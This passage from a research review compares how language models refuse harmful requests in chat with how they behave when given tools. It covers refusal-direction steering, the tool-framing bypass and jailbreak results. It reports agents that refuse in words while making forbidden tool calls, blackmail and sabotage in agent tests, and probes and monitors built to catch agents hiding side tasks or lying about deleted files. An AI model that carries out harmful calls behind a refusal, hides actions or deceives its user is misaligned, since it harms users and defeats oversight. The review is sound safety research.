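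The evidence for a raised threshold is strongest in Qwen3-8B, both Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, because more than 90% of their conversational replies to harmful requests cite harm. It is weaker in the Llama models, where most refusals give no reason.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that when a model refused a request in both settings, the refusal with tools was generally easier to disrupt.

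### Where the result may not hold

The team switched reasoning off wherever a model allowed it, so the results apply to models that answer or act immediately. GPT-OSS-20B still reasons first, which puts its decision position before the reasoning and possibly long before the decision. In the October logs run, the reasoning before the tool call might restore the refusal or remove it, and this experiment can't show which.

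GPT-OSS-20B is also the only mixture-of-experts model of the eight, so it sends each token through only a few of its many smaller subnetworks. Its refusal rate drops 20 points with tools, much as it does in the other models, but the neuron experiment fails on it and sometimes gives the opposite result. The drop in refusals therefore seems to apply to more models than the neuron-level explanation does.

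It is also not known which stage of training produces the difference. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use repeatedly pairs structured tool descriptions with taking action, so the format itself makes models more likely to act instead of refusing. That would fit their finding about JSON, but testing it would require comparing a model before and after that training.

Finally, the evidence for a raised threshold is a correlation between harm readings and refusals. Gupta and colleagues raised the harm reading in the tool setting in five models to see whether the refusals returned, but Rodríguez and colleagues didn't run this test.

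## Restoring the chat refusal signal during tool calls

A model can refuse a request in words and carry it out with a tool in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports tests of six frontier models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave each model mock tools from six regulated fields, such as medicine and finance, and asked for forbidden data, mostly with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training). Every model had at least some runs, out of 17,420 in total, in which it made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final text. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation before each call, in about 5% of the runs on harmful requests. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79.3%).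 For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7.2%.

Because the scored text comes after the calls, some of these models may have looked up the data and then declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest a "dual pathway", in which separate processes partly govern text and tool calls, and safety training mostly affects the text. Their data limit how separate the two can be, because safety instructions clearly affect the calls too. The system prompt about authorisation raised the share of runs without a forbidden call in all six models, from 31% to 73% in GPT-5.2.

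The wording of a request also affects refusal. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* rewrote harmful requests as tool operations, and refusal fell by 10.9 to 40.2 percentage points in three models over 1,040 matched pairs. The largest drop was in GPT-OSS-20B, about twice the drop that Rodríguez and colleagues found in the same model without rewording the request.

These behavioural results don't show what happens inside the model. Gupta and colleagues examined the hidden states of five open-weight models and tried to bring refusals back during tool calls by restoring the refusal signal from chat.

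### Matched requests and conditioned divergence

The benchmark has 2,304 prompts, half harmful and half benign, in groups of three. Each group has one plain chat prompt, one that includes tools and a request to use them, and one that also adds pressure. The prompts in a group have the same intent but are worded differently.

The tools cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Simple coded rules define 20 forbidden actions. One rule fires when the model requests a patient's protected health information, and others fire when an approval ticket is missing or contains text such as "skip_approval". The rules fire on only 1.4 to 3.4% of benign runs with tools.

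The main measure is conditioned divergence, the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools:

$$D=\frac{N(\text{refused in chat and unsafe with tools})}{N(\text{refused in chat})}$$

If a model refuses 200 of 400 harmful requests in chat, and makes an unsafe call on 50 of those 200 when given tools, its conditioned divergence is 25%. The 200 requests it didn't refuse in chat don't affect this figure. The refusal and the call come from different runs, unlike in Cartagena and Teixeira's measure, so a high value doesn't mean the model contradicted itself within a run.

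The table gives the results without added pressure. The last column follows from the paper's totals.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

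Within each model, the requests it refused in chat were less likely than the others to end in an unsafe tool call, so some of the refusal carries over. Gupta and colleagues conclude that text refusal doesn't predict tool-call safety. That is true when comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refuse equally often in chat but differ widely when they use tools.

Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure is weak evidence of good judgement.

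### A weaker signal that still predicts the call

The team's "refusal direction" is a harm direction, taken from the chat prompts at the decision position. For each model, they picked the layer within a set range where the harmful and benign averages were furthest apart. This layer was between 81 and 84% of the way through the network.

On harmful requests, the average score along this direction was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models. Llama-3.1-70B showed no significant drop. The drops were modest. In Mistral, tools lowered the harmful score by 1.4 units, about a fifth of the gap of about 7 units between harmful and benign requests in chat. In Gemma, whose hidden states have a much larger scale, tools lowered it by 2,902 units, about a sixth of the gap of about 18,500.

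The paper reports this drop only for harmful requests. If the drop were as large for benign requests, the cause would be an offset, like the general shift that Rodríguez and colleagues found.

Lower scores were associated with unsafe calls in every model, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. The AUROC was highest for Llama, the one model whose average score did not drop from chat to tool calls. This is possible because a score can rank requests within the tool setting even if its average is the same as in chat.

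Part of this accuracy may come from the system prompt. The benchmark uses three versions, which strongly affect the calls. In Gemma, conditioned divergence was 25% with the neutral prompt, 3% with the safety-minded one and 20% with the one encouraging tool use. If each version covered an equal share of the refused requests, knowing only the version would predict unsafe calls on those requests with an AUROC of about 0.68. The hidden-state score reached 0.79 on all requests. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.66, against 0.86 for the hidden-state score. The score probably adds some information beyond the system prompt, but less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

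It is also unclear whether the score predicts unsafe calls in particular. When the models called a tool on a harmful request, 73 to 100% of the calls were unsafe, so predicting an unsafe call is nearly the same task as predicting any call.

### Putting the chat value back

If tools cause unsafe calls by weakening the refusal signal, restoring it should prevent them. For each model, Gupta and colleagues patched the chat score into 300 harmful prompts with tools and counted how many unsafe calls this prevented.

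| Model | Unsafe calls that reverted | No call instead | Safe call instead | Unsafe share of calls still made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 13% | 6% | 93% |
| Command-R-7B | 34% | 29% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 87% | 3% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 9% | 3% | 96% |

With the chat refusal signal restored, four models still made at least two thirds of their unsafe tool calls. Gemma is the exception, with 90% of its unsafe calls prevented, but that figure comes from only about 39 unsafe runs.

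This is roughly as expected, given the higher refusal threshold that Rodríguez and colleagues found with tools. But the patch changes only one direction at one layer, and refusal may also depend on other directions or layers. In Llama and Command-R, the harm direction computed with tools points well away from the one computed in chat, so the patched state may not resemble the model's usual state in either setting. Patching along the tool direction would have been a useful comparison.

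Llama's 13% is hard to interpret, because on average there was no lost signal to restore. Individual runs still changed, some up and some down. Without a comparison to equally large changes in random directions, we can't tell how many of the reversals in any model came from restoring the signal rather than from disturbing the model. Llama's results also vary more than the other models'. Before any intervention, its unsafe rate was 29% in the behavioural test and 61% in the patching test.

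Gupta and colleagues treat it as a weakness that most reversals came from the model making no call. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and is much the same as refusing in chat. The share of unsafe calls among those it still makes is also bound to stay high when the user is asking for something forbidden. The more important concern is that the same change might also stop the model from calling tools for legitimate work, which the patching test did not measure because it used only harmful prompts.

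### What steering costs

The steering test does include benign requests. The team added multiples of the chat direction while the model had access to tools. The table shows results for the smallest multiple they tried and, where the output was still coherent, the next larger one.

| Model and strength | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Any call on benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, weaker | 54% → 39% | 66% → 63% |
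| Qwen3-14B, stronger | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% |
| Mistral-7B, weaker | 27% → 17% | 51% → 52% |
| Mistral-7B, stronger | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% |
| Command-R-7B, weaker | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% |
| Gemma-3-27B, weaker | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, weaker | 52% → 36% | 93% → 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, stronger | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% |

No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls while leaving benign tool use intact. In Gemma, steering removed a larger share of benign calls than of unsafe ones, so the model's 90% result in the patching test looks more like a general drop in tool calls than a restored refusal.

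In Qwen, Mistral and Command-R, the weaker pushes removed between about a quarter and two thirds of the unsafe calls and almost none of the benign ones. In Command-R, however, refusals of benign requests rose from 3% to 18%, so the call rate understates the effect on benign requests. The direction therefore has some selective effect in these models, but this disappears when the push is strong enough to stop nearly all calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also finds that the effect of a chat refusal direction on tool calls depends on the model.

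### Why a good predictor can be a poor control

In Qwen and Llama, a lower score predicts unsafe calls, but removing the direction altogether reduces them. If a low score caused unsafe calls, removal should have increased them. On 200 harmful prompts with tools, removal reduced unsafe calls from 46% to 24% in Qwen and from 45% to 36% in Llama. Unsafe calls rose from 12% to 18% in Command-R and barely changed in Mistral, while Gemma's output broke down.

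A score can predict tool calls because something else influences both. Suppose that naming a tool in the prompt lowers the score by 1, and that this drop raises the model's inclination to call the tool by 1. Suppose that naming the tool also raises that inclination by 4 through a separate route. The score would predict the calls perfectly, but restoring it would undo only 1 of the 5 points. This could be happening in the benchmark because, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the prompts that come with tools are also worded differently.

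The best direction for prediction can also differ from the best direction for control. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, ranging from the plain difference between averages to directions that also corrected for how widely the hidden states scatter. The best probes used some of this correction and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as the plain difference did, at the same level of side effects.

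For example, if one coordinate of the hidden state contains the concept plus the topic of the text, and another contains only the topic, the best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the topic. Steering along that probe applies part of the push to the second coordinate, which changes the topic but not the concept.

This can't be the main reason steering disappointed Gupta and colleagues, because they already used the plain difference. But it suggests that a better-fitted probe could predict unsafe calls more accurately than theirs did, without being any better for steering.

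A concept can also be readable at a layer where steering has no effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that factual concepts were present in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, but steering had no effect until later layers. This problem is less likely here because the layers in this study are late.

### When ablation increases refusal

The chat results are also odd, because ablation raised Qwen3-14B's refusal rate from 78% to 94%, whereas it had removed refusals in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Removing a random direction left the rate at 78%, so the increase depended on which direction was removed.

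One possible reason is that ablation sets the score to zero, which need not be neutral. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general point that the resulting state may not be meaningful. If benign requests averaged −400 and harmful ones −100, zero would lie beyond the harmful average, so ablation would make both kinds of request look more harmful on average.

As a control, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the direction so that the model's average state scored zero along it. Ablation then moves every request to the average. Refusal in Qwen still rose, to 95%, so an off-centre zero probably doesn't explain the rise there. In Gemma, plain ablation ruined the output, and the adjusted version raised refusal from 66% to 100%.

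A likelier explanation is that the directions carry much more than refusal. The original method rejects a direction if ablating it changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. The divergence was 1.59 for Qwen's direction and 11.34 for Gemma's. Ablating a direction can also lower refusal even if the direction isn't specific to refusal. In Llama, ablating the chat direction lowered refusal from 69% to 62%, but ablating the direction of the model's average state, which has no particular connection with harm, lowered it to 34%.

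A direction fitted to tool calls may give better control. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models made unsafe calls on each of a set of harmful requests, and built a direction from how the hidden states at the end of the prompt varied with that rate. Steering Llama-3.1-70B against a direction mapped from the 8B model lowered unsafe calls by 35 percentage points, though the drop ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the calls. Across all the interventions, accuracy on the function-calling benchmark BFCL fell by at most 2.84 points.

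That is a much smaller loss than the chat direction caused in the same model. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Bonás and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept the loss on benign tasks small, and BFCL consists of ordinary function calls. The benign requests in the other study come with the same sensitive tools as the harmful ones, so they are a harder test of whether steering can separate the two.

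### The angle between chat and tools, in two studies

Gupta and colleagues also computed a harm direction from the prompts with tools and compared it with the chat direction, as Rodríguez and colleagues did. The table gives the cosines for the four model families in both studies.

| Family | Gupta and colleagues | Rodríguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.21 (3.1-70B) | 0.26 (3.1-70B), 0.22 (3.1-8B) |
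| Qwen | 0.74 (3-14B) | 0.61 (3-32B), 0.54 (3-8B) |
| Mistral | 0.77 (7B) | 0.47 (Ministral-3-8B) |
| Gemma | 0.80 (3-27B) | 0.25 (4-12B), 0.22 (4-31B) |

Llama-3.1-70B is the only model that both teams tested. They used different requests and tools, but both found that its chat and tool-call directions are 75 to 78 degrees apart. Rodríguez and colleagues could also estimate the stricter refusal direction for this model. After adjusting for noise, the cosine between that direction in chat and in tool calls fell from 0.54 in earlier layers to 0.25 in later ones. A large rotation in this model is therefore one of the better-supported findings about chat and tool use.

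The Gemma results look contradictory, but they come from different model generations and different layers. Gupta and colleagues measured Gemma 3 at 82% of its depth, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues used the deepest layer they had examined in Gemma 4. In most of their models the cosine falls with depth, so the choice of layer could account for part of the gap. Separating the effects of generation and layer would require testing both generations on the same requests at the same relative depth.

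For Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, Gupta and colleagues conclude that tools weaken the signal along a shared axis instead of rotating it. This slightly overstates the case, because the cosines of 0.74 to 0.80 correspond to rotations of 37 to 42 degrees. A small angle also doesn't mean that refusal carries over well. Qwen3-14B has one of the smaller angles of the five models but by far the highest conditioned divergence, while Command-R has the lowest divergence despite a cosine of 0.39, or about 67 degrees.

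## Refusing in words while calling the tool

If a single internal decision controlled both what a model says and which tools it calls, the model wouldn't refuse a request and call a tool to carry it out in the same turn. *Before Retrieval Begins* tests this in seven open-weight models by counting the turns that contain both a refusal and such a call, steering the models along a refusal direction taken from text, and checking whether training them to refuse in text also reduces harmful tool calls.

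### One web page and one tool

Each of the 296 test requests asks the model to open a given web address and use the page for something harmful. The harmful behaviours come from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The only tool fetches the text of a page, so the model can see the address but not the text when it decides whether to call the tool. When asked to summarise the same pages, the models called the tool 95 to 100% of the time, so any reluctance to call it comes from the harmful request.

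The pages come from an earlier paper by the same team, *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026). In that work, one language model searched the web for pages relevant to each behaviour, and another rated them from 1 (argues against the behaviour) to 5 (directly enables it). The new study uses the most enabling page for each behaviour, so its rates of harm after a call are probably higher than they would be with typical pages.

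A model that makes no tool call can still answer harmfully from memory. The team therefore had GPT-4o rate the harm in every final response from 1 to 5, whether or not the model had called a tool, and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful.

| Model | Called the tool | Calls with a written refusal | Harmful responses after a call | Harmful responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 23.7% | 51.1% | 32.8% |
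| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 11.5% | 60.1% | 42.2% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 44.0% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 27.5% | 68.7% | 42.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 46.6% | 86.8% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 43.2% | 78.2% | 55.7% |

Mistral-7B's results show why harm should be measured in responses both with and without a tool call. The model called the tool on only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but 64.5% of its responses without a call were harmful. Across the seven models, responses without a call add 11.2 percentage points to the average rate of harm, and Mistral-7B accounts for about three quarters of that.

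The rates for the two smallest Llama models depend heavily on the cut-off. If only scores of 4 or 5 count as harmful, the rate of harm after a call falls to 24.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and 17.9% in Llama-3.2-3B.

Fetching a page changes nothing in the world, so "harm" here means harmful text. The call can still make that text more harmful. In the earlier study, Nawal and colleagues found that harm averaged 2.66 on the same scale when eight models fetched a page and answered in one step, compared with 2.44 when they fetched it first and received the harmful request in the next turn. These results may not hold for tools that delete files or send money, because a model may treat those actions as more serious than reading a page.

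### A refusal and a call in the same turn

The models made 1,274 tool calls on harmful requests, and 33.6% of those calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. GPT-4o counted text as a refusal only if it objected to the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise disallowed. In the October logs run, the equivalent would be the model writing that it can't help destroy evidence and calling delete_files in the same turn.

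Cartagena and Teixeira counted only refusals in the final text, not those in such turns. Here the model refuses before it sees the page, so the page can't have prompted the refusal.

There is an innocent explanation. The request has two parts, opening a page and using it for harm, and a model could do the first while declining the second. The final responses show that this can't be the whole story. In Mistral-Nemo, 46.6% of calls came with a refusal and 86.8% led to a harmful response. Those add up to 133.4%, so at least a third of its calls must have had both. The same arithmetic gives at least 21% for Hermes and Qwen. In those runs the model refused, fetched the page and then helped anyway. (In the other four models, the percentages are compatible with no overlap at all.)

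### Which part of the request stops the call

To see what the models react to, the team split requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), a requested operation ("explain how to produce") and a detail that makes the request more specific ("step by step"). Only 147 of the 296 behaviours split cleanly. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote versions with every combination of a neutral topic, a neutral operation and no added detail. The table gives the average share of requests on which the seven models called the tool.

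| Other parts kept from the harmful request | Neutral operation | Harmful operation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 74.0% | 12.3 points |
| Detail | 83.3% | 70.6% | 12.7 points |
| Topic | 84.8% | 66.3% | 18.5 points |
| Topic and detail | 81.6% | 48.8% | 32.8 points |

The four differences average 19 points, the paper's headline effect for the operation. The average effect is 8 points for the topic and 7 for the detail, but the effect of each part depends on the others. The harmful topic lowers calls by less than 2 points when the operation is neutral and by 8 to 22 points when the operation is harmful. The models seem to react more to how harmful the whole request is than to any one phrase.

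In a separate test that supports this, the team kept the topic and the page the same but asked for something protective or educational. Six of the models called the tool on at least 99.7% of these requests.

The operation's effect ranged from 40.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B to −6.1 in Mistral-7B, where a harmful operation made calls slightly more likely. It was 23 to 51 points in three closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5).

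Replacing the operation changes both the wording and the meaning, and the team acknowledges that the design can't separate their effects. A general effect of verbs is an unlikely explanation, though. Gong and colleagues found that "discuss" almost stopped calls to a file-writing tool, but here it was one of the neutral replacements, which had the highest call rates.

### Three directions at the decision position

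The team computed three directions from hidden states at the decision position. The operation direction is the difference between requests with a harmful operation and requests with a neutral one. The call direction is the difference, among requests with a harmful operation, between those that led to a call and those that didn't. The text refusal direction is the difference between refusals on safety grounds and compliant answers in runs without the tool. It meets the strict definition of a refusal direction.

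In all seven models, the call direction points away from both other directions. Its cosine with the operation direction ranges from −0.44 to −0.95, while the cosines for random directions stay within 0.06 of zero. The two weakest values, for Mistral-Nemo and Qwen, come from earlier layers. At the last layer, the cosine is below −0.8 in both models.

Some of this opposition is almost automatic. When an operation is harmful, a model is less likely to call the tool and more likely to refuse, and if it doesn't call the tool, it writes prose instead. In late layers, all three directions may partly reflect whether the next token starts a tool call or a sentence such as "I can't help with that".

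Two interventions test whether the directions affect the call. In the first, the team used one set of behaviours to compute the operation direction and choose its layer, then ablated the direction on other behaviours. In the second, they steered along the text refusal direction. The table gives the change in call rate, in percentage points, beyond what a random direction caused. Brackets mark changes whose 95% interval includes zero.

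| Model | Cosine, operation and call | Operation direction ablated | Steered along text refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.95 | (−2.6) | inconclusive |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.82 | +2.0 | −5.8 |
| Hermes-3-8B | −0.83 | +7.0 | −33.3 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | −0.83 | +8.0 | inconclusive |
| Mistral-7B | −0.80 | (−0.5) | inconclusive |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −0.44 | +9.5 | −71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.46 | (+0.7) | +11.9 |

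Ablating the operation direction increased tool calls on harmful requests in four of the seven models, by 2.0 to 9.5 points. The cosines did not predict which models ablation would affect. Llama-3.2-3B had the strongest opposition between directions but showed no clear effect, while Mistral-Nemo had the weakest opposition and showed the largest effect.

Ablation looked much stronger when the team chose the layer and measured the effect on the same requests, raising calls by 12.8 to 50.7 points in five models. In Granite the rise was 50.7 points, compared with 8.0 on new behaviours. The direction is a difference of averages over hundreds of requests, which leaves little room to overfit, so the choice of layer may explain most of that gap. In Qwen, ablating the layer 9 direction lowered calls by 3.1 points, while ablating the layer 28 direction raised them by 29.3.

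The direction isn't specific to harmful operations either. In Mistral-7B, ablating it raised the tool-call rate by 4.8 points on requests with a neutral operation and had no clear effect on requests with a harmful one. A probe on the hidden states also did little better than a classifier that used only the request text. In six models, the probe separated calls on harmful operations from calls on fully neutral requests with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, and the text classifier reached 0.97 to 0.98.

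Steering along text refusal had larger effects, ranging from a fall of 71.4 points to a rise of 11.9. The three inconclusive results aren't evidence that refusal and calling are separate. In Llama-3.2-3B and Granite, steering along the random direction disrupted calling too much for a fair comparison, and Mistral-7B made too few calls for the rate to fall much further.

The sizes and signs of the effects also need some caution. The team chose each model's dose using the same requests it used to report the effect, which tends to inflate the effect. Doses could also be negative, which pushes the model away from refusal, so a fall in one model and a rise in another aren't necessarily opposite reactions to the same push. The four conclusive results do show that the text refusal direction influences the call more than a random direction does.

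### Teaching refusal without tools

For the last experiment, the team fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful behaviours paired with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. The training text contained no tools, and none of the harmful behaviours in it appear in the test.

| Model | Calls on harmful requests | Calls on benign requests after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
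| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, harmful calls fell by 19.6 to 61.5 points, and the models still made nearly all their benign calls. The other four gave no clean result. Llama-3.2-3B made almost a fifth fewer benign calls, Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool altogether, and Qwen got stuck repeating tool-call tokens.

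The team used one recipe and one random seed per model, so the size of any single drop is uncertain. The drop in Llama-3.1-8B is the least certain of the three. In a separate test of safety prompts, the same untrained model called the tool on 81.1% of harmful requests, so changing the set-up alone can apparently move its rate by about 11 points.

The high benign rates are also weaker evidence of selectivity than they look, because they started so close to 100%. In Mistral-Nemo, training cut the odds of a harmful call by a factor of about 22, from 8.9 to 1 down to 0.4 to 1. If it had cut the odds of a benign call by the same factor, a benign call rate of 99.8% would have fallen to about 96%. The measured rate after training was 95.9%. For Hermes, the same calculation also gives about 96%, and the measured rate was 94.9%.

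A general reluctance to call tools could therefore produce the results in both columns of the table, and training on 160 examples with no tool calls might well create that reluctance. Two controls would help. One is to test the trained model on benign requests for which the untrained model calls the tool only about 70% of the time, and the other is to train a model on the 80 harmless pairs alone.

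### One signal, two thresholds

Steering and training both had the smallest effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a larger one in Hermes and the largest in Mistral-Nemo, the three models with clean training results. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the order also matches how often each model called the tool to begin with, which limits how far its rate can fall. Still, steering along the refusal direction beat a random direction by 33 and 71 points, which shouldn't happen if calling the tool had nothing to do with text refusal.

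Oddly, the more influence refusal has on a model's calls, the more often its turns contain both a refusal and a call. The rate is 11.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, 44.0% in Hermes and 46.6% in Mistral-Nemo.

One shared signal with different thresholds for refusing in words and withholding a call would explain this. In the earlier example, those thresholds were 1 and 3. A request at 2 would therefore get a refusal and a call in the same turn, and raising the signal by 1.5 would stop the call. This would fit the higher bar for refusing with tools that Rodríguez and colleagues found. It would also make the 33.6% figure weak evidence about how separate the two mechanisms are. Nobody has measured the signal in these turns, so this is only a hypothesis, and Qwen's results don't obviously fit it.

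How strongly text refusal is linked to tool calling probably depends on post-training. Hermes and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same pretrained model, yet steering along the text-refusal direction changed Hermes's tool-call rate nearly six times as much as Llama's.

### Words that stop an action

Refusal training could also affect tool calls through the text a model writes before them. If a model learns to open with "I can't", whatever it writes next, including a call, is conditioned on those words. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested the effect of such an opening. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary agent tasks, which raised the share of harmful web tasks it completed from 23.8% to 61.9%.

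Forcing every response to begin with "I can't" made the web agent refuse every harmful task. The coding agent refused only 11.1% of harmful tasks and still completed 48.1%, compared with 63.4% without the forced opening. The forced opening also roughly halved the agents' success on benign tasks.

Training directly on tool tasks can work where the text-only recipe failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of harmful and benign tool requests. Its refusal rate on the harmful tasks in AgentHarm rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, while its refusal rate on the benign versions rose from 0% to 5.7%. The difference from the text-only result doesn't prove that tool examples are necessary, because the AgentAlign dataset has 18,749 examples and the text-only one has 160.

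What a model learns in training can transfer poorly even when no tools are involved. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, paired multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions with questions about what it would do in a matching situation. When they trained models to reverse their answers to one kind of question, the answers to the other kind changed much less, and often in the wrong direction. Both kinds are text with two options, so the difference between text and tool calls can't explain the poor transfer here.

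The best evidence that chat training can change how a model acts with tools comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It reports that Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat without tools and didn't prevent misconduct in agent tests where the model could blackmail someone or sabotage research. But training on a different chat-only dataset, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of such misconduct from 22% to about 1%. Training on about 10,000 agent scenarios much like the tests, in which the model behaved well, cut it only to 15%.

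Blackmail on the model's own initiative is a different failure from carrying out a user's harmful request. But the quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%. The text-only recipe in *Before Retrieval Begins* contains only eight stock refusals, so it is a weak test of how much chat training can improve tool calls.

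## Deception probes moved from chat answers to agent steps

Researchers can look for refusal in what a model writes and in the tool calls it withholds. Deception is harder to locate because most tool calls don't assert anything. For example, when the agent in the October logs run calls delete_files, the call is neither true nor false. If the agent lies, it does so later, when it tells the user what it did. To look for deception at every step, researchers have to turn each action into a statement, most simply by asking the model about it.

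Deception probes come from work on chat answers. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes in scenarios, such as one about insider trading, where a model deceived without being told to. They also applied the probes to the model's reply to a follow-up question about its answer. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

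### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took the follow-up question from chat to agents. They try to detect knowing falsehoods and avoid the word "deception", which usually implies intent. A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, even if the statement is true. Omissions and misleading statements that the model believes to be true don't count.

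The definition depends on what a model believes, and the team accepts three ways to establish that. The context may contain clear evidence, such as a tool result. The model may give a different answer once the researchers remove some pressure or incentive. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact in question. A falsehood is contextual if the evidence is in the context and introspective otherwise.

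If a tool returns "412 files deleted" and the agent tells the user that it changed nothing, anyone with the transcript can label the statement as false. This is a contextual falsehood. An introspective falsehood, such as a model's false denial that it has a hidden goal, can't be labelled from the transcript alone, because the same denial can be true for one model and false for another. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, and one labelled set works for every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained their probes almost entirely on them and tested whether the probes also detect introspective falsehoods.

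### Training on replies to a question

The training data, called FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters are existing conversations with a follow-up question added at the end. For example, an assistant answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, and the label depends only on whether the last reply is honest. A false answer followed by an honest "No" counts as honest, so a probe has to detect whether the last reply fits what came before, not just whether the conversation contains a lie.

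Most of the rest come from models that lied in games, under pressure or while playing disreputable characters. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning, and nearly all come from models other than the ones the team probed.

The team trained four kinds of probe on six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of each model's depth. The table gives their size for Qwen3.5-397B and their AUROC on held-out FIBS transcripts. For the first two kinds, the AUROC is the average over six separate probes, one per layer.

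| Probe | What it reads | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | last token of the reply | 25 thousand | 0.925 |
| Small neural network | last token of the reply | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| Covariance (EFC) | whole last exchange | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | whole last exchange | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The covariance probe uses the average of the hidden states over the last exchange and how their components vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

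### A question after every tool call

The agent tests use SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of simulated tasks. In every run, the user gives the agent an ordinary task. In some runs, the system prompt also gives the agent a side task and tells it to hide the side task from the user.

After each tool call, the researchers append a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They insert the reply themselves instead of having the model write it, using "Yes." in one version and "No." in the other. They run the probe on each version and use the difference between the two outputs as the score. Subtracting cancels anything in the context that raises or lowers both outputs equally.

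On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% in SHADE-Arena and 98.0% in BashArena. The best monitors that read the agent's actions as text, without its reasoning, reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The difference was larger at a threshold that flagged 1% of negative steps. There, the covariance probe caught 73% of positive steps in both settings, while the same model reading its own transcripts as text caught 30% and 42%.

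The larger probes aren't always better. At the same strict threshold in SHADE-Arena, the covariance probe caught 64.5% of positive steps in Kimi K3, while the linear probe caught only 16.4%. In Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught more, 45.6% against 29.1%. All four kinds of probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. On Qwen3.5-2B, changing the wording of the question could change a probe's AUROC by 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on the Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. The method seems to depend on how well the model can answer a question about what it has just done.

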